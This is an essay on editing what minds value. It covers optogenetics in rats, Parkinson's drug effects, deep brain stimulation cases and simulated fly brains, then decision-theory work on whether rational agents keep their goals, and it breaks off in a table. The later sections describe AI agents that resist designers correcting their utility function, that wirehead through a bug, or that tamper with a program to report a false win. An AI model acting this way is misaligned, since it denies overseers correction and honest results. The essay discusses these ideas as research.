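Berridge's group has come closer to choosing the target of a rat's desire by using light to stimulate the central amygdala, a small cluster of neurons that helps give rewards and threats their importance. In this method, called optogenetics, a virus carries the gene for a light-sensitive protein into the neurons, and laser light from an implanted fibre then makes them fire. The group switches on the laser only when the rat is dealing with one of its options.

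In 2014, Robinson, Warlow and Berridge paired the laser with one of two otherwise equal sugar rewards, and the rats focused on that reward and worked harder for it. In *Optogenetic Activation of the Central Amygdala Generates Addiction-like Preference for Reward* (2018), Tom, Ahuja and colleagues also offered rats two levers that both earned sugar, with the laser paired with only one. The rats came to press that lever almost exclusively.

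Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020), in *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, then let rats choose between two different rewards by poking their noses into one hole for sugar or another for an intravenous dose of cocaine. Five control rats, whose neurons did not respond to the laser, chose the laser-paired option about half the time. Of eleven rats with responsive neurons, five had the laser paired with sugar and six had it paired with cocaine. By the fourth day, these eleven rats chose the paired reward 87 per cent of the time, whichever it was, so the experimenters had in effect decided which reward each rat would pursue.

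In one part of the study, a metal rod stuck out of the wall and shocked any rat that touched it. The laser came on whenever a rat was within two centimetres of the rod. Control rats touched it once or twice and then stayed as far away as they could, and most of them kicked bedding over it, as rats do with threats. The stimulated rats kept returning, and took an average of five shocks on the first day, seven on the second and eight on the third. About two-thirds of them nibbled the rod. All five that met a barrier climbed over it to reach the rod. The stimulated rats also worked to hear a sound that they had previously heard only near the rod.

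The shocks apparently still hurt, because the rats flinched at every one. When the experimenters turned the laser off, seven of eight rats cut their visits by more than half, and they began burying the rod. Warlow and colleagues think the rats wanted the rod and not the shocks, since the animals sniffed it closely and sometimes seemed to hold a paw back. The researchers consider this perhaps the strongest demonstration so far of wanting without liking.

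The laser could not make the rats want just anything. They showed no special interest in a wooden block or in a dummy rod that gave no shocks, even when the laser came on nearby. Only 7 of 29 rats worked reliably for the laser alone. Warlow and colleagues suggest that stimulation can make a target desirable only if the target already activates the brain's motivational circuits, pleasantly or unpleasantly. The same stimulation also made rats freeze for longer when a tone warned of a shock they could not escape. Unlike one of Mark's sliders, then, the stimulation produced attraction in one situation and fear in another.

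Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, repeated the shock-rod experiment and narrowed down the cells responsible. Stimulated rats took about 14 shocks a session, compared with fewer than 2 for controls, and would sometimes have taken more if the experimenters had not stopped at 20. Stimulating only the neurons with the D1 type of dopamine receptor worked as well as stimulating all of them. With the laser off, the D1 rats' contacts with the rod fell to less than 15 per cent of their earlier level. Most of the attraction returned when the experimenters turned the laser back on the next day. The rats wanted the rod for about as long as the stimulation lasted.

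Enjoyment of the laser can't fully explain why the rats put up with the shocks, though the groups were too small to rule out that it contributed. Nguyen and Berridge found that about 60 per cent of the rats in the two attracted groups would work for the laser alone, a larger share than in 2020. But the rats that wouldn't work for it were still strongly attracted to the rod. Any rat could also have had the laser without a shock by sitting near the rod and not touching it, but none did.

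The replication came from Berridge's own laboratory. Patricia Janak's group at Johns Hopkins University has tested the central amygdala independently, with more mixed results. In *Encoding and context-dependent control of reward consumption within the central nucleus* (2024), Fraser, Kim and colleagues gave rats two bottles and turned on the laser when they licked from one of them. If both bottles held the same drink, the rats drank more from the laser-paired one. The laser could also reverse a mild preference for sugar over a similar sweet carbohydrate. But when the rats chose between alcohol and sugar, they greatly preferred sugar, and pairing the laser with alcohol did not reliably make them drink more alcohol.

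This fits the cocaine experiment fairly well, because Warlow's control rats liked sugar and cocaine about equally, so the laser only had to shift an even preference. It fits the shock rod experiment badly, because rats normally flee the rod, which makes it much further from being wanted than alcohol is. The rats near the rod had no sugar to go to instead, which might explain the different result, but nobody has tested this by offering rats a choice between the rod and a favourite drink.

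Janak's group also found that stimulation is rewarding in itself. Chaloux-Pinette, Mirelez-Prince and colleagues (2024), in *Optogenetic Central Amygdala Stimulation is Highly Reinforcing and Strongly Outcompetes Fentanyl Self-Administration*, report that male rats strongly preferred the stimulation to the opioid fentanyl, while females did not. The simpler explanation therefore remains possible, at least for some rats and some ways of stimulating. Castro, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *The Central Nucleus of the Amygdala Encodes the Motivation to Pursue Ethanol*, recorded from the region without stimulating it and found neurons that responded to each stage of seeking alcohol, from the first cue to the licking. So the laser probably exaggerates something the amygdala already does.

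Strengthening an attraction and reversing an aversion may need different cells. In *Corticotropin releasing factor (CRF) systems*, whenever rats took one of two identical doses of cocaine, researchers stimulated neurons that release CRF, a stress-related chemical. The rats came to prefer that dose by four to one and would work twice as hard for it. Yet when Nguyen and Berridge stimulated CRF neurons in the amygdala of rats near the shock rod, the rats avoided the rod just as controls did. If human brains are similar, a setting that could deepen Ruth's interest in the piano might do nothing for a man who hates music.

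### Gambling and sorting under dopamine drugs

Nobody has tested whether stimulating a human amygdala with a laser changes what the person wants, but neurologists regularly give people with Parkinson's disease dopamine agonists, drugs that imitate dopamine at its receptors and ease stiffness and slowness. Some patients then begin to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively, often with no history of doing so. Doctors call these impulse-control disorders.

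Corvol and colleagues (2018), in *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease*, interviewed 411 French patients yearly. Among those who had no impulse control disorder at the start, about 46 per cent developed at least one within five years. The figure was about 52 per cent for patients who had ever taken a dopamine agonist and 12 per cent for those who never had. These figures cover all impulse control disorders, so the share who developed a gambling problem was smaller.

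Doctors did not assign the drugs at random, so patients who took agonists may already have differed from the others. But the risk rose with the dose and length of treatment, and the behaviour tended to fade after patients stopped taking the drug. These patterns would be hard to explain if the drug were not a cause. The drug reaches the whole brain and carries no information about gambling or shopping, so patients' histories and surroundings must largely determine what they start to want.

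A rarer effect is punding, a word that came from Swedish amphetamine users. People who do it spend hours on a pointless task, such as sorting buttons or taking a radio apart and laying out the pieces. They may find it soothing and resent interruptions, even though they know it achieves nothing. Evans and colleagues (2004) found punding in 14 per cent of the patients they surveyed in London, while Miyasaki and colleagues (2007) found it in only 1.4 per cent of theirs in Toronto. The surveys used different criteria and different mixes of patients, and punding can be hard to distinguish from a long-standing hobby such as mending radios.

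Punding somewhat resembles the life of Peer in *Permutation City*, who gives himself one absorbing occupation after another, except that Peer's software makes him find each one deeply worthwhile. A man who sorts buttons until four in the morning and thinks it a waste of time has a new motive, but his opinion of what matters in life hasn't changed. Many patients who gamble are horrified by their gambling. Dopamine drugs can evidently create powerful wants, but these often conflict with values the patient still holds.

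### The man who became a Johnny Cash fan

*A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes a better candidate for a new value, in a patient called Mr. B. He had suffered from obsessive-compulsive disorder for 46 years, and drugs and therapy had not helped enough. In 2006, when he was 59, surgeons implanted electrodes aimed at the nucleus accumbens. In deep brain stimulation, a battery under the skin sends continuous electrical pulses through such electrodes. Over six months his symptoms fell from extremely severe to mild. He felt calm and confident, and began calling himself "Mr. B. II".

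Mr. B. had never cared much about music. For decades he had listened to Dutch-language songs, the Beatles and his favorite, the Rolling Stones. About half a year after the operation, he heard Johnny Cash's "Ring of Fire" on the radio and found it deeply moving. From then on he listened to almost nothing but Cash, and years later he still wasn't tired of him. He bought all the CDs and DVDs, came to prefer the fuller voice of Cash's later years, and walked up and down the room feeling like the hero of a film.

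Whenever the batteries ran down, he stopped playing Cash without noticing that he had and went back to his old favourites.

Mantione and colleagues take this as a sign that stimulation directly caused the new taste. That is plausible, but the batteries ran down at unplanned moments, and nobody tested Mr. B. by switching the current on and off without his knowledge. How stimulation would have caused the new taste is even less certain. The electrodes may have changed how his brain responds to rhythm and tone, or they may have made him confident, which may in turn have led him to feel that Cash suited him. Mr. B. said that Cash seemed to go with the stimulation.

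Wanting and liking rose together in Mr. B., unlike in the rats at the shock rod. He took great pleasure in the songs, felt no compulsion to play them and was not anxious when he couldn't. He seems to have been entirely happy with his new taste. But nobody chose Johnny Cash for him. The surgeons were treating his obsessions, and he happened to hear the song on the radio. If he had heard a different singer that day, he might have become a fan of that singer instead, or developed no new taste at all.

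Loving a singer's records is also different from believing, after reflection, that the music is worth a large part of one's life. The case report describes what Mr. B. played and how it made him feel, but not whether he would have defended the place he gave to Cash or chosen to keep it. Rats cannot answer such questions. So there is good evidence that changing a brain's activity can produce a strong want, and one case in which a whole taste appeared along with it. No one has yet picked a value, put it into a brain and found that the person endorses it on reflection.

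### A little happier, please

"How Happy Is Too Happy?", a 2012 medical paper, describes a patient who wanted a say in the voltage of his brain stimulator. According to Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, he was a 33-year-old German man with obsessive-compulsive disorder and severe anxiety, and he too had electrodes in the nucleus accumbens. After a battery change in Tübingen, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried one voltage after another while the patient rated his happiness and anxiety out of ten.

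At one volt his happiness was about 2 and his anxiety 8. At two volts they were 3 and 6. At four volts he was smiling broadly, with happiness at 10 and no anxiety, and he compared the feeling to being high on drugs. At five volts he called it fantastic but a bit too much, and his anxiety rose back to 7. The two men settled on three volts, which put both ratings at about normal.

The next day, before going home, he asked for more, because he wanted to be a little happier in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused and explained that living in permanent rapture might be unhealthy. The patient gave in, came back for a few check-ups and then disappeared.

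The voltage changed this man's mood within minutes, but it didn't give him a new goal, apart from wanting to turn up the voltage. His ratings also show how narrow the useful range can be. One volt separated a normal mood from bliss, and one more brought back most of the anxiety. These ratings come from one patient in a single session, and he knew that Synofzik was changing the voltage, so the exact numbers mean little. But anyone who hoped to set a mood by steadily increasing one quantity would have to allow for such a reversal.

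Nautilus also describes an American woman who did control her own stimulator, and whose case appeared in the journal *Pain* in 1986. Surgeons had placed an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to relieve chronic pain. She found the stimulation erotic, particularly near full power, and began to spend whole days pressing the button. Over two years she lost interest in her husband and children, neglected to wash, and brought on several episodes of irregular heartbeat. The finger she used on the control developed an open sore. Her family eventually pushed her to get help.

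The neurologist Helen Mayberg, who pioneered deep brain stimulation for depression, expects this sort of trouble from any attempt to stimulate the brain's reward system, and warns of patients who demand more and more current. The psychiatrist Thomas Schläpfer, who treats depression by stimulating part of that system, says he has never seen it make a patient manic. When the current is too high, his patients just feel a tingling, as if they had drunk too much coffee.

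## How an emulated brain could be edited to value a chosen goal

An edit to an emulation could be far more precise than a drug or an electrode, but only if the model included the mechanisms that produce motivation and the editor knew which numbers to change. Researchers have already made a similar edit to a simulated fruit fly, causing it to avoid a smell it used to approach. Their control experiments show that such an edit can easily go wrong without anyone noticing.

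### What the model has to contain

An emulation starts from a connectome, a map of which neurons connect and how many synapses (junctions where one neuron passes a signal to another) each connection has. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, points out that the map omits the exact strength of each synapse, the delay before its signal arrives and the electrical properties of the neurons. Modellers commonly assume that twenty synapses have twice the effect of ten. That is a better guess for flies, whose brains are wired much alike, than for mammals, where learning does more to shape the cortex. Much of what makes somebody love Schubert may lie in the synapse strengths that the map omits.

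The emulation also needs the slow chemical signals, such as dopamine and hormones, whose combined effect the gain κ summarises. Without them, a model rat might contain everything the rat had learned about salt but be unable to become hungry for it. Zanichelli and colleagues explain that the electron microscopes used for nearly all current brain maps record very little about which receptors a synapse has. An editor who wanted to adjust a circuit's sensitivity to dopamine would therefore not find it in the scan. Expansion microscopy, a newer method, swells the tissue until its synapses are visible under a light microscope, and it can label particular molecules at the same time.

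Zanichelli and colleagues set a minimum standard for calling a model an emulation. The model must include several chemical systems that affect one another, and connections that grow and disappear as the brain learns. A brain in a virtual world would also need signals from a body. Without them, an upload might never feel hungry unless an operator set its hormone levels.

### How far emulation has got

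No model meets that standard yet. Among animals that walk, the fruit fly has the most advanced brain model. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of the fly brain with more than 127,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. They gave every neuron the same electrical properties and adjusted only one number, the overall strength of a synapse. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) reports that 91 per cent of the model's 164 tested predictions agreed with experiments, although the model left out neuromodulation and internal states.

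Those predictions mainly concerned feeding and grooming circuits. Zanichelli and colleagues note that the model treats dopamine neurons as ordinary excitatory neurons, which only make the next neuron more likely to fire. Dopamine in the model therefore can't make a fly want sugar more than it did an hour ago.

*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer et al., 2026) describes a larger model, built from the brain and nerve cord of one female fly, with 172,433 neurons connected to a simulated body. The simulated fly navigated around walls to reach 95 per cent of odour sources. When the researchers shuffled the wiring but kept each neuron's number of connections, it reached only 18 per cent. This model also lacks neuromodulation. A thirsty real fly extends its mouthparts when it tastes water, but the model has nothing corresponding to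 thirst, and water alone does not make the relevant motor neuron fire.

Researchers are beginning to supply some of the missing parts. *Synaptic connectome of a neurosecretory network in the Drosophila brain* (McKim and Zandawala, 2026) maps the connections of the fly's hormone-releasing system, which helps explain how what a fly senses affects its hormones. Modellers would still need to know what each hormone does when it reaches its target. *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes a digital fly in which researchers at the Janelia Research Campus linked each of the 96 leg muscles to the neurons that contract it. So far, researchers have used such models to study walking and flight rather than what a fly wants.

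The largest simulations of mammal brains are much less faithful to any particular animal. Dueweke (2025), writing for the Allen Institute, describes a simulation of a whole mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses. The largest detailed wiring map of a mouse brain covers about a cubic millimetre, so nobody could have copied all those connections from one mouse. The cortex also doesn't include the nucleus accumbens or the midbrain neurons that release dopamine. The simulation may help researchers study how epilepsy spreads, but it doesn't reproduce any particular mouse's food preferences.

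### Changing what a simulated fly seeks

To edit a desire, the editor first has to find the brain activity that represents the thing desired. In a real fly, each smell activates a particular 5 to 10 per cent of the Kenyon cells, which are neurons in a region called the mushroom body. In the model that Minnick and colleagues built directly from the brain map, 68 per cent responded, and the cells that responded most strongly were almost the same for two different smells. About two-thirds of the cells fired even with no smell at all. An editor looking for the cells that represented one smell in this model would have found cells that were not specific to any smell.

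The researchers traced most of the problem to one class of connections at an earlier stage of smell processing. When they reduced these connections to 15 per cent of their assumed strength, activity fell to roughly the natural range and the two smells became distinguishable. The editor of a human emulation might ask the upload to think about the piano and record which neurons fired, but some of those neurons would probably also fire when the upload thought about its old teacher or the house where it learned to play.

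Next, the editor has to find what carries the object's value. The Kenyon cells send signals to 104 output neurons, some of which promote approach and others avoidance. Minnick and colleagues call the balance between the two groups the valence. When they removed the mushroom body, the fly walked normally but never reached the source of a smell. Setting the valence by hand to nearly its usual number fully restored the fly's approach. They knew where to look because other researchers had already studied the same neurons in real flies. Nobody knows of an equivalent set of neurons for a person's love of music, and the value a person places on music may well be spread over many places in the brain.

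The third step is to change the value. Minnick and colleagues exposed the fly to the smell together with a signal that stood for punishment. Whenever the two coincided, the program weakened connections from active Kenyon cells to a chosen group of output neurons, most of them ones that promote approach. The average strength of these connections fell by almost three-quarters, and the valence fell from 1.41 to −0.33. Before training, all twenty simulated flies reached the source of the smell, and afterwards none did. (The flies had the same wiring but different starting conditions.)

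At a low learning rate, the valence fell to 0.44, but all twenty flies still reached the source, so an editor who watched only their behaviour would have thought that the change had done nothing. Tripling the rate brought the valence down to −0.21, and none of the flies reached the source. The effect also depended on where the weakening occurred. When the researchers allowed the same weakening throughout the output neurons, most flies walked past the smell without turning towards it or away.

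The editor would then run a test copy and look for side effects. In the original model, Minnick and colleagues also gave the punishment signal without the smell. Those flies avoided the smell just as thoroughly afterwards, so the change had not depended on the smell. In the corrected model, the signal alone did not change the flies' behaviour, and they avoided the smell only when the two had been paired. Both models would have passed a test that checked only whether a trained fly avoided the smell.

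Even in the corrected model, the change spread to similar smells. Each test smell activated five types of receptor. A second smell that shared three of them showed 70 to 96 per cent of the change, and one that shared none showed 13 to 28 per cent. An upload that edited itself to love the piano might also become fond of the harpsichord, which would be harmless, or of typing, which it may not have wanted.

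A copy can also behave convincingly for the wrong reasons. *The digital sphinx* (Tuthill, 2026) describes a hybrid that a University of Washington group made from a worm's connectome and a fly's simulated body. A separate network learned to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements, and the result walked very much like a fly. A worm has no legs, so the realistic walking revealed nothing about how either animal moves. Similarly, an edited upload that plays the piano all day may not value it as intended, so the editor would have to examine the simulated brain activity behind the behaviour.

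The last step is to keep the edit or load the saved version. Loading it is easy if somebody still wants to do so. Deciding when to end the test is harder because some effects take weeks to appear.

The fly experiment is a very simple case. The researchers wrote the rule that steers the fly, so the network supplied only the valence. The punishment signal also came from their program rather than from the fly's own dopamine neurons. Finally, they turned an existing attraction into an aversion, while most people who want to edit their values would like to gain a new passion.

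### Table legs or a friend

One of Peer's passions in *Permutation City* is making wooden table legs. Suppose that before the edit, making a table leg has a value of 0.1 for him and a friend's company has a value of 0.5. Suppose his chance of choosing each is proportional to exp(5 × value), where exp(x) is e (about 2.72) raised to the power x. For the legs, exp(0.5) is about 1.65, and for the friend, exp(2.5) is about 12.18, so his chance of choosing the legs is 1.65 ÷ (1.65 + 12.18), or about 12 per cent.

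| Change | Value of legs | Value of friend's company | Chance of choosing legs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.5 | 12% |
| Multiply the legs' value by 10 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 92% |
| Multiply both values by 10 | 1.0 | 5.0 | About 1 in 485 million |
| Add 0.9 to both values | 1.0 | 1.4 | 12% |

Raising the value of the legs alone gives Peer a new favourite occupation, and he chooses the legs 92 per cent of the time. If both values are multiplied instead, he almost never chooses the legs, even though their value is just as high. Only the difference between the values matters in this formula, and multiplying both increases it from 0.4 to 4, which strengthens Peer's existing preference for his friend. Adding the same amount to both values changes nothing.

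An editor who wants to create a passion has to raise one value by a larger factor than its rivals. Some Parkinson's patients gamble when they take dopamine drugs, which suggests that the drugs raise some values more than others. Alternatively, gambling may already have been near the top for these patients at the moments when they gave in.

Even a precise edit to one value affects a person's other choices. Suppose Peer is hungry, and a meal has a value of 0.8. Before the edit to the legs, he chooses the meal 80 per cent of the time when all three options are available. Afterwards, he chooses it only 25 per cent of the time, even though the edit did not change his appetite.

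The edit may also wear off, because prediction errors correct the brain's stored values. If the editor raises the stored value of a table leg to 1.0 but finishing one still gives a reward of only 0.1, each leg will disappoint Peer. If each disappointment closes a tenth of the gap, the stored value will fall below 0.5 after eight legs, and Peer will again prefer his friend. To make the passion last, the editor would have to change how rewarding the finished leg is, or stop the value from being corrected. Without correction, Peer would stay just as eager to make the next leg even if the last ten had all split on the lathe.

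### From a smell to justice

The brain's representation of justice is harder to find than that of a table leg or a smell, because justice has no shape or feel and activates no known receptors. If an upload wanted to care more about justice, the editor could show a copy of the upload hundreds of just and unjust acts and look for activity that distinguishes them. But a pattern that fits all the examples may represent something that merely accompanies justice, such as other people's approval or the solemnity of a courtroom.

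In *Diaspora*, Egan describes a similar distinction in how a new mind develops. The mind first develops "traps", small detectors that fire at the picture of a lion or at the word "lion". Later it develops symbols, which connect the lion to everything the mind knows about lions and can become active when no lion is in view. If an editor increased the value of a trap, the mind might merely enjoy pictures of lions. To make it care about lions, the editor would have to change the symbol, which has no clear boundary because it is connected to so much else.

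The editor could test an edited copy with cases where the usual signs of justice are misleading. One such case is a trial with a dignified judge, a cheering crowd and a conviction that the copy knows is based on forged evidence. If the copy is delighted with the verdict, the edit has attached value to the wrong thing.

Even with a perfect test, neuroscience can't settle what justice requires. If two women win a prize for a project on which one did most of the work, people who care deeply about justice disagree about whether they should split the money equally. The editor must therefore either choose a side or let the upload work out the answer, in which case its conclusions may surprise everyone, as the Canon's did in *Quarantine*.

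### What wanting cannot supply

Someone who loves making table legs also knows how to use a lathe, can tell a good leg from a poor one, and feels proud or annoyed depending on the result. If an edit gave Peer only the urge to make them, he might resemble the Parkinson's patients who compulsively sorted buttons. A concern for justice needs even more support, from beliefs about what people are owed, the ability to notice when somebody has been cheated, and some tendency to feel anger or guilt about it.

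An editor might try to copy these skills and beliefs from a person who already has them. But they develop along with the rest of a brain, so the connections that make a carpenter's hands steady may do nothing useful in another person's brain. Egan describes polises that assemble their software citizens from standard parts, whereas in Konishi the parts grow together and adapt to each other as they form, which resolves most incompatibilities without an outside mind-builder.

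A better plan for Peer would be for the editor to make woodwork attractive and rewarding to him, give him a lathe and let him practise. Over a few months his skill and standards would grow in the usual way, and they would fit his brain because his brain had produced them. The plan is less reliable for justice, because someone newly intent on it could learn from bad teachers and become self-righteous and bullying instead of fair-minded. Either way, the editor would learn whether the plan had worked only after the copy had lived through those months.

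### A brain that was never built for editing

In *Growing Up Is Hard* (2009), the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky explains why changes to a human brain are likely to have unwelcome side effects. One of his examples is Williams syndrome, a genetic condition whose carriers are often talkative and exceptionally friendly to strangers, but struggle with arithmetic and simple problems about shapes. Yudkowsky follows a suggestion by the anthropologist Terrence Deacon that other brain regions are smaller in these people while the front is not enlarged, so signals from the front have more influence. If this is right, a change in the balance between regions can alter a person's whole social character without adding anything to the parts that deal with people.

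Yudkowsky also argues that evolution has tested human brains only under the conditions they met. Brains can lose a neuron without trouble, because that happens all the time. No ancestor had a desire for table legs that was ten times as strong as a normal desire, so natural selection has had no chance to remove whatever problems such a desire would cause.

When Minnick and colleagues removed a random fifth of the simulated fly's neurons, it still reached 2.5 of 3 sources on average. When they instead removed only the 1 per cent with the most synapses, it reached none and could hardly move its legs. An editor who changed a few heavily connected neurons because they seemed important to a desire might disable much else that the brain does.

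Testing each change separately wouldn't always reveal the danger. Minnick and colleagues silenced several types of neuron in the part of the model that processes smells. Based on the effect of silencing each type alone, silencing the three largest types together should have left 46 per cent of the Kenyon cells active, but it left only 25 per cent. A person who made three small edits, each harmless when tested alone, might likewise get a result that none of the tests predicted.

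Real brains tolerate some drastic interventions. Mr. B.'s unplanned love of Johnny Cash apparently did him no harm. His case makes it credible that some strong new tastes are safe, but it gives an editor no method for finding them.

### Trial and error on copies

An editor who can't predict an edit's side effects could still find them by testing many edits on copies of the brain, then keep the edit that works best. This is a serious reply to Yudkowsky, because trial and error doesn't require anyone to understand why an edit works. Evolution also proceeded without understanding, and unlike the editor, it couldn't restore a saved version after a failure.

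After the release of a new fly connectome in September 2026, people posted demonstrations of virtual flies playing games and trading cryptocurrency, and one Reddit user worried that somebody might torture them. Mineault replies that nobody has uploaded a fly and that the virtual brains are not conscious. That reply is easy to accept for flies, and Minnick and colleagues could run twenty of them in each condition and switch them off with little objection.

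If uploads can feel, testing edits on copies of a person could cause suffering. Only a copy complete enough to be miserable can show whether an edit makes a person miserable. Suppose an editor wants to make Peer enjoy woodwork and tries a thousand settings, running a copy of him with each for a month. The copies will live for about 83 years in total. If a tenth of them spend the month in terror or despair, their combined suffering will last more than eight years.

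The editor could reduce the harm by testing isolated circuits first, but these tests can't show how an edit affects friendships. Short tests would limit the suffering but miss effects that develop slowly. In Konishi, the conceptory can abandon a faulty mind before it becomes self-aware. A copy of an adult is self-aware from its first moment, so the editor can't test it before it reaches that stage.

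The original could agree to the trials beforehand, and every copy would remember having agreed. That makes the experiment fairer. But volunteers in ordinary medical trials can also withdraw, and an edit might remove a copy's wish to withdraw. Copies that did withdraw, or that were happy, would have a reasonable claim to go on living. The editor might then have to look after several hundred slightly different versions of Peer.

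## Whether a rational agent would choose to change its own values

Suppose the trials have gone well, and an editor can offer Peer a setting that will make him love woodwork and change nothing else about him. He has to decide whether to accept while he still places almost no value on woodwork. The best-known argument about such choices concludes that a rational agent would nearly always refuse. The argument is good, but the agents it describes differ from people in several ways that matter for many of the edits people would most want to make.

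### The pill that Gandhi refuses

Yudkowsky's favourite illustration is a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. *Preference Stability* explains that Gandhi knows what the pill does, so he expects that he will commit murder if he takes it. He thinks that would be bad, so he refuses. He might be very pleased with himself after taking the pill, but that gives him no reason to take it now.

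The argument doesn't depend on Gandhi's being good. A machine that always does whatever it expects to produce the most paperclips would choose to keep caring about paperclips, because its later self would otherwise make fewer of them.

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that almost all advanced artificial agents would protect their utility functions in this way. A utility function assigns each possible outcome a number for how desirable it is. In Self-Aware Systems' *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro explains that an agent would need one because, for example, a machine that likes both chess and checkers has to weigh the two whenever it decides what to play. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) describes a robot that cares only about chess. It would resist being made to enjoy checkers as well, because the change would lead it to play less chess.

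The robot's case is closer than Gandhi's to the edits that uploads might consider. The robot would refuse a harmless second hobby, even if it went on liking chess just as much, because the hobby would take time away from chess. By the same reasoning, a father who cared only about his children would refuse a passion for woodwork that took up his evenings.

In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow used decision theory to examine how far a rational agent's choice to keep or change its values depends on what it wants. Gallow found that even an agent with randomly selected basic desires has some bias towards choices that preserve those desires.

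### The current-value test

The rule that Gandhi follows is the current-value test. Let U be the agent's present utility function and U′ the one it is thinking of adopting. The agent should adopt U′ if and only if

E[U | adopt U′] > E[U | keep U]

E[U | adopt U′] is the expected value of U if the agent adopts U′, which is the average of U over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. U appears on both sides because the agent judges both options by its current values. The agent uses U′ only to predict what it would do after the change.

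*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) explains why an agent has to use its current utility function to decide whether to change it. A machine that makes paperclips and is considering a switch to thumbtacks needs some way to compare the two goals. Because it hasn't switched yet, it compares them by how many paperclips each would lead to, so it will usually keep the paperclip goal.

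Under this test, an agent's present values can include its own future happiness. If Peer now wants to be cheerful next year, and woodwork would cheer him up, his present values give him a reason to make the edit. Whether the edited Peer would be better off is a separate question. Gandhi presumably wants to be happy too, but he cares far more about other people's lives.

### Three kinds of agent and a bug in a chess game

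Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the argument into mathematics. In their model, the agent does something in the world at each step and also picks the utility function it will use next, which can be the one it already has. Each step earns a score between 0 and 1, and the discount factor γ makes later scores count for less. The agent chooses whatever has the highest value, Q, and Everitt and colleagues compare three ways of calculating it:

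Hedonistic agent: Q = E[uₜ₊₁ + γV(π)]

Ignorant agent: Q = E[uₜ + γV(π)]

Realistic agent: Q = E[uₜ + γV(πₜ₊₁)]

Here uₜ is the agent's present utility function, and uₜ₊₁ is the one it has picked for the next step. V is the value it expects from everything after that. π is its present policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, and πₜ₊₁ is its policy after the modification.

A hedonistic agent scores each part of the future by the utility function it will have at that time. Ignorant and realistic agents both score the whole future by their present utility function. An ignorant agent assumes that it will go on choosing as it does now, however it modifies itself, while a realistic agent foresees that a changed self will choose differently.

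Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that plays chess by typing its moves and gets a reward for winning. Because of a bug in the program, typing a certain command changes the agent's utility function to one that returns 1 whatever happens.

The hedonistic agent types the command. Everitt and colleagues prove that this is the best choice by the agent's own method of scoring, because it then expects a perfect 1 at every step. The total is 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9, and no other policy can exceed it. Once the agent has typed the command, it has no reason to play chess well. In the worst case, it cares only about surviving to keep receiving perfect scores.

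The ignorant agent expects to act the same way in future whether or not it changes its values. Under the proof, both choices are therefore equally good, so the agent is indifferent between them and might damage itself by accident. Carver makes a similar mistake in "Axiomatic" when he fails to foresee how his implant will affect his reasons for revenge.

The realistic agent doesn't exploit the bug, because it can see that an agent that gave every position a perfect score would play worse chess. Everitt and colleagues prove that if this agent's original policy is the best one by its original utility function, every later policy it adopts will choose equally good actions by that function. The agent may still rewrite itself to think faster. The guarantee covers only situations that the agent reaches, and it doesn't stop the agent from cheating in other ways, such as tampering with the chessboard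 program to report a win.

The proof also assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do to it, and that a modification can affect the agent's utility and the world's response only through what the agent then does. Everitt and colleagues call part of the result "nearly tautological", since an agent that perfectly maximises its original utility function will do well by that function. The more useful finding is that the other two kinds of agent don't protect their goals. Omohundro's argument therefore holds only for an agent that both foresees the change and judges it by its present values.

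Hibbard (2012) had already proved a similar result in *Model-based Utility Functions*. In Hibbard's model, a policy picks an action together with the policy to use afterwards, and the best policy always picks the best available pair. If it could do strictly better by replacing itself with a rival, then after some later observation the rival would have to pick a better pair than the best policy would. No rival can do that, so the best policy cannot gain by replacing itself.

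Hibbard assumes a constant discount rate, an agent that modifies itself only for a strict improvement, and an environment that can neither read nor alter the agent's program. Everitt and colleagues drop the requirement of a strict improvement. They point out that Hibbard shows only that one of the best policies involves no self-modification, and that this holds even for ignorant agents.

The realistic agent may protect its goals too well. Everitt and colleagues warn that it will resist designers who try to correct a badly written utility function. If its utility function is supposed to change as it learns, it will want to turn itself into an agent that no longer learns. An upload who reasoned this way at twenty would try to keep the same values forever.

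She could avoid this if her values already allowed for learning. Miller and colleagues give the example of a machine whose utility function favors one outcome if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. When somebody settles the conjecture, the machine changes what it pursues, but its utility function stays the same. The twenty-year-old could likewise care about whatever she would think worthwhile after more experience. But she would have to care about this in advance, and she would need a way to tell whether experience had taught her something or merely changed her.

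### Ten hours a week

Nadia, an upload, has ten free hours a week to divide between mathematics and her friends. Suppose the value of each is the square root of the hours she gives it, so the first hour of either adds more than the ninth. She weights the two equally, so the value of her week is

0.5√m + 0.5√f

where m is the hours of mathematics and f the hours with friends. She does best by spending five hours on each, for a total of 2.24.

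Nadia is considering an edit that would change her weights to 0.9 for mathematics and 0.1 for friends. After the edit, she would spend nearly all her free time on mathematics and about seven minutes a week with her friends. Her week would be worth 2.86 by the new weights, so she would be very satisfied with it, but only 1.75 by the old ones. A hedonistic agent would make the edit, and a realistic one would not.

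This assumes that loving mathematics more wouldn't make Nadia any better at it, which is probably wrong. A passionate mathematician thinks about a problem in the shower and doesn't give up after the third failed attempt. The last column of the table therefore shows how much her output (the value of the mathematics she does in a given number of hours) would have to rise to make up for the lost time with friends, judged by her old weights.

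| Weights after the edit (mathematics, friends) | Hours of mathematics | Value by new weights | Value by old weights | Rise in output needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 (no edit) | 5.0 | 2.24 | 2.24 | None |
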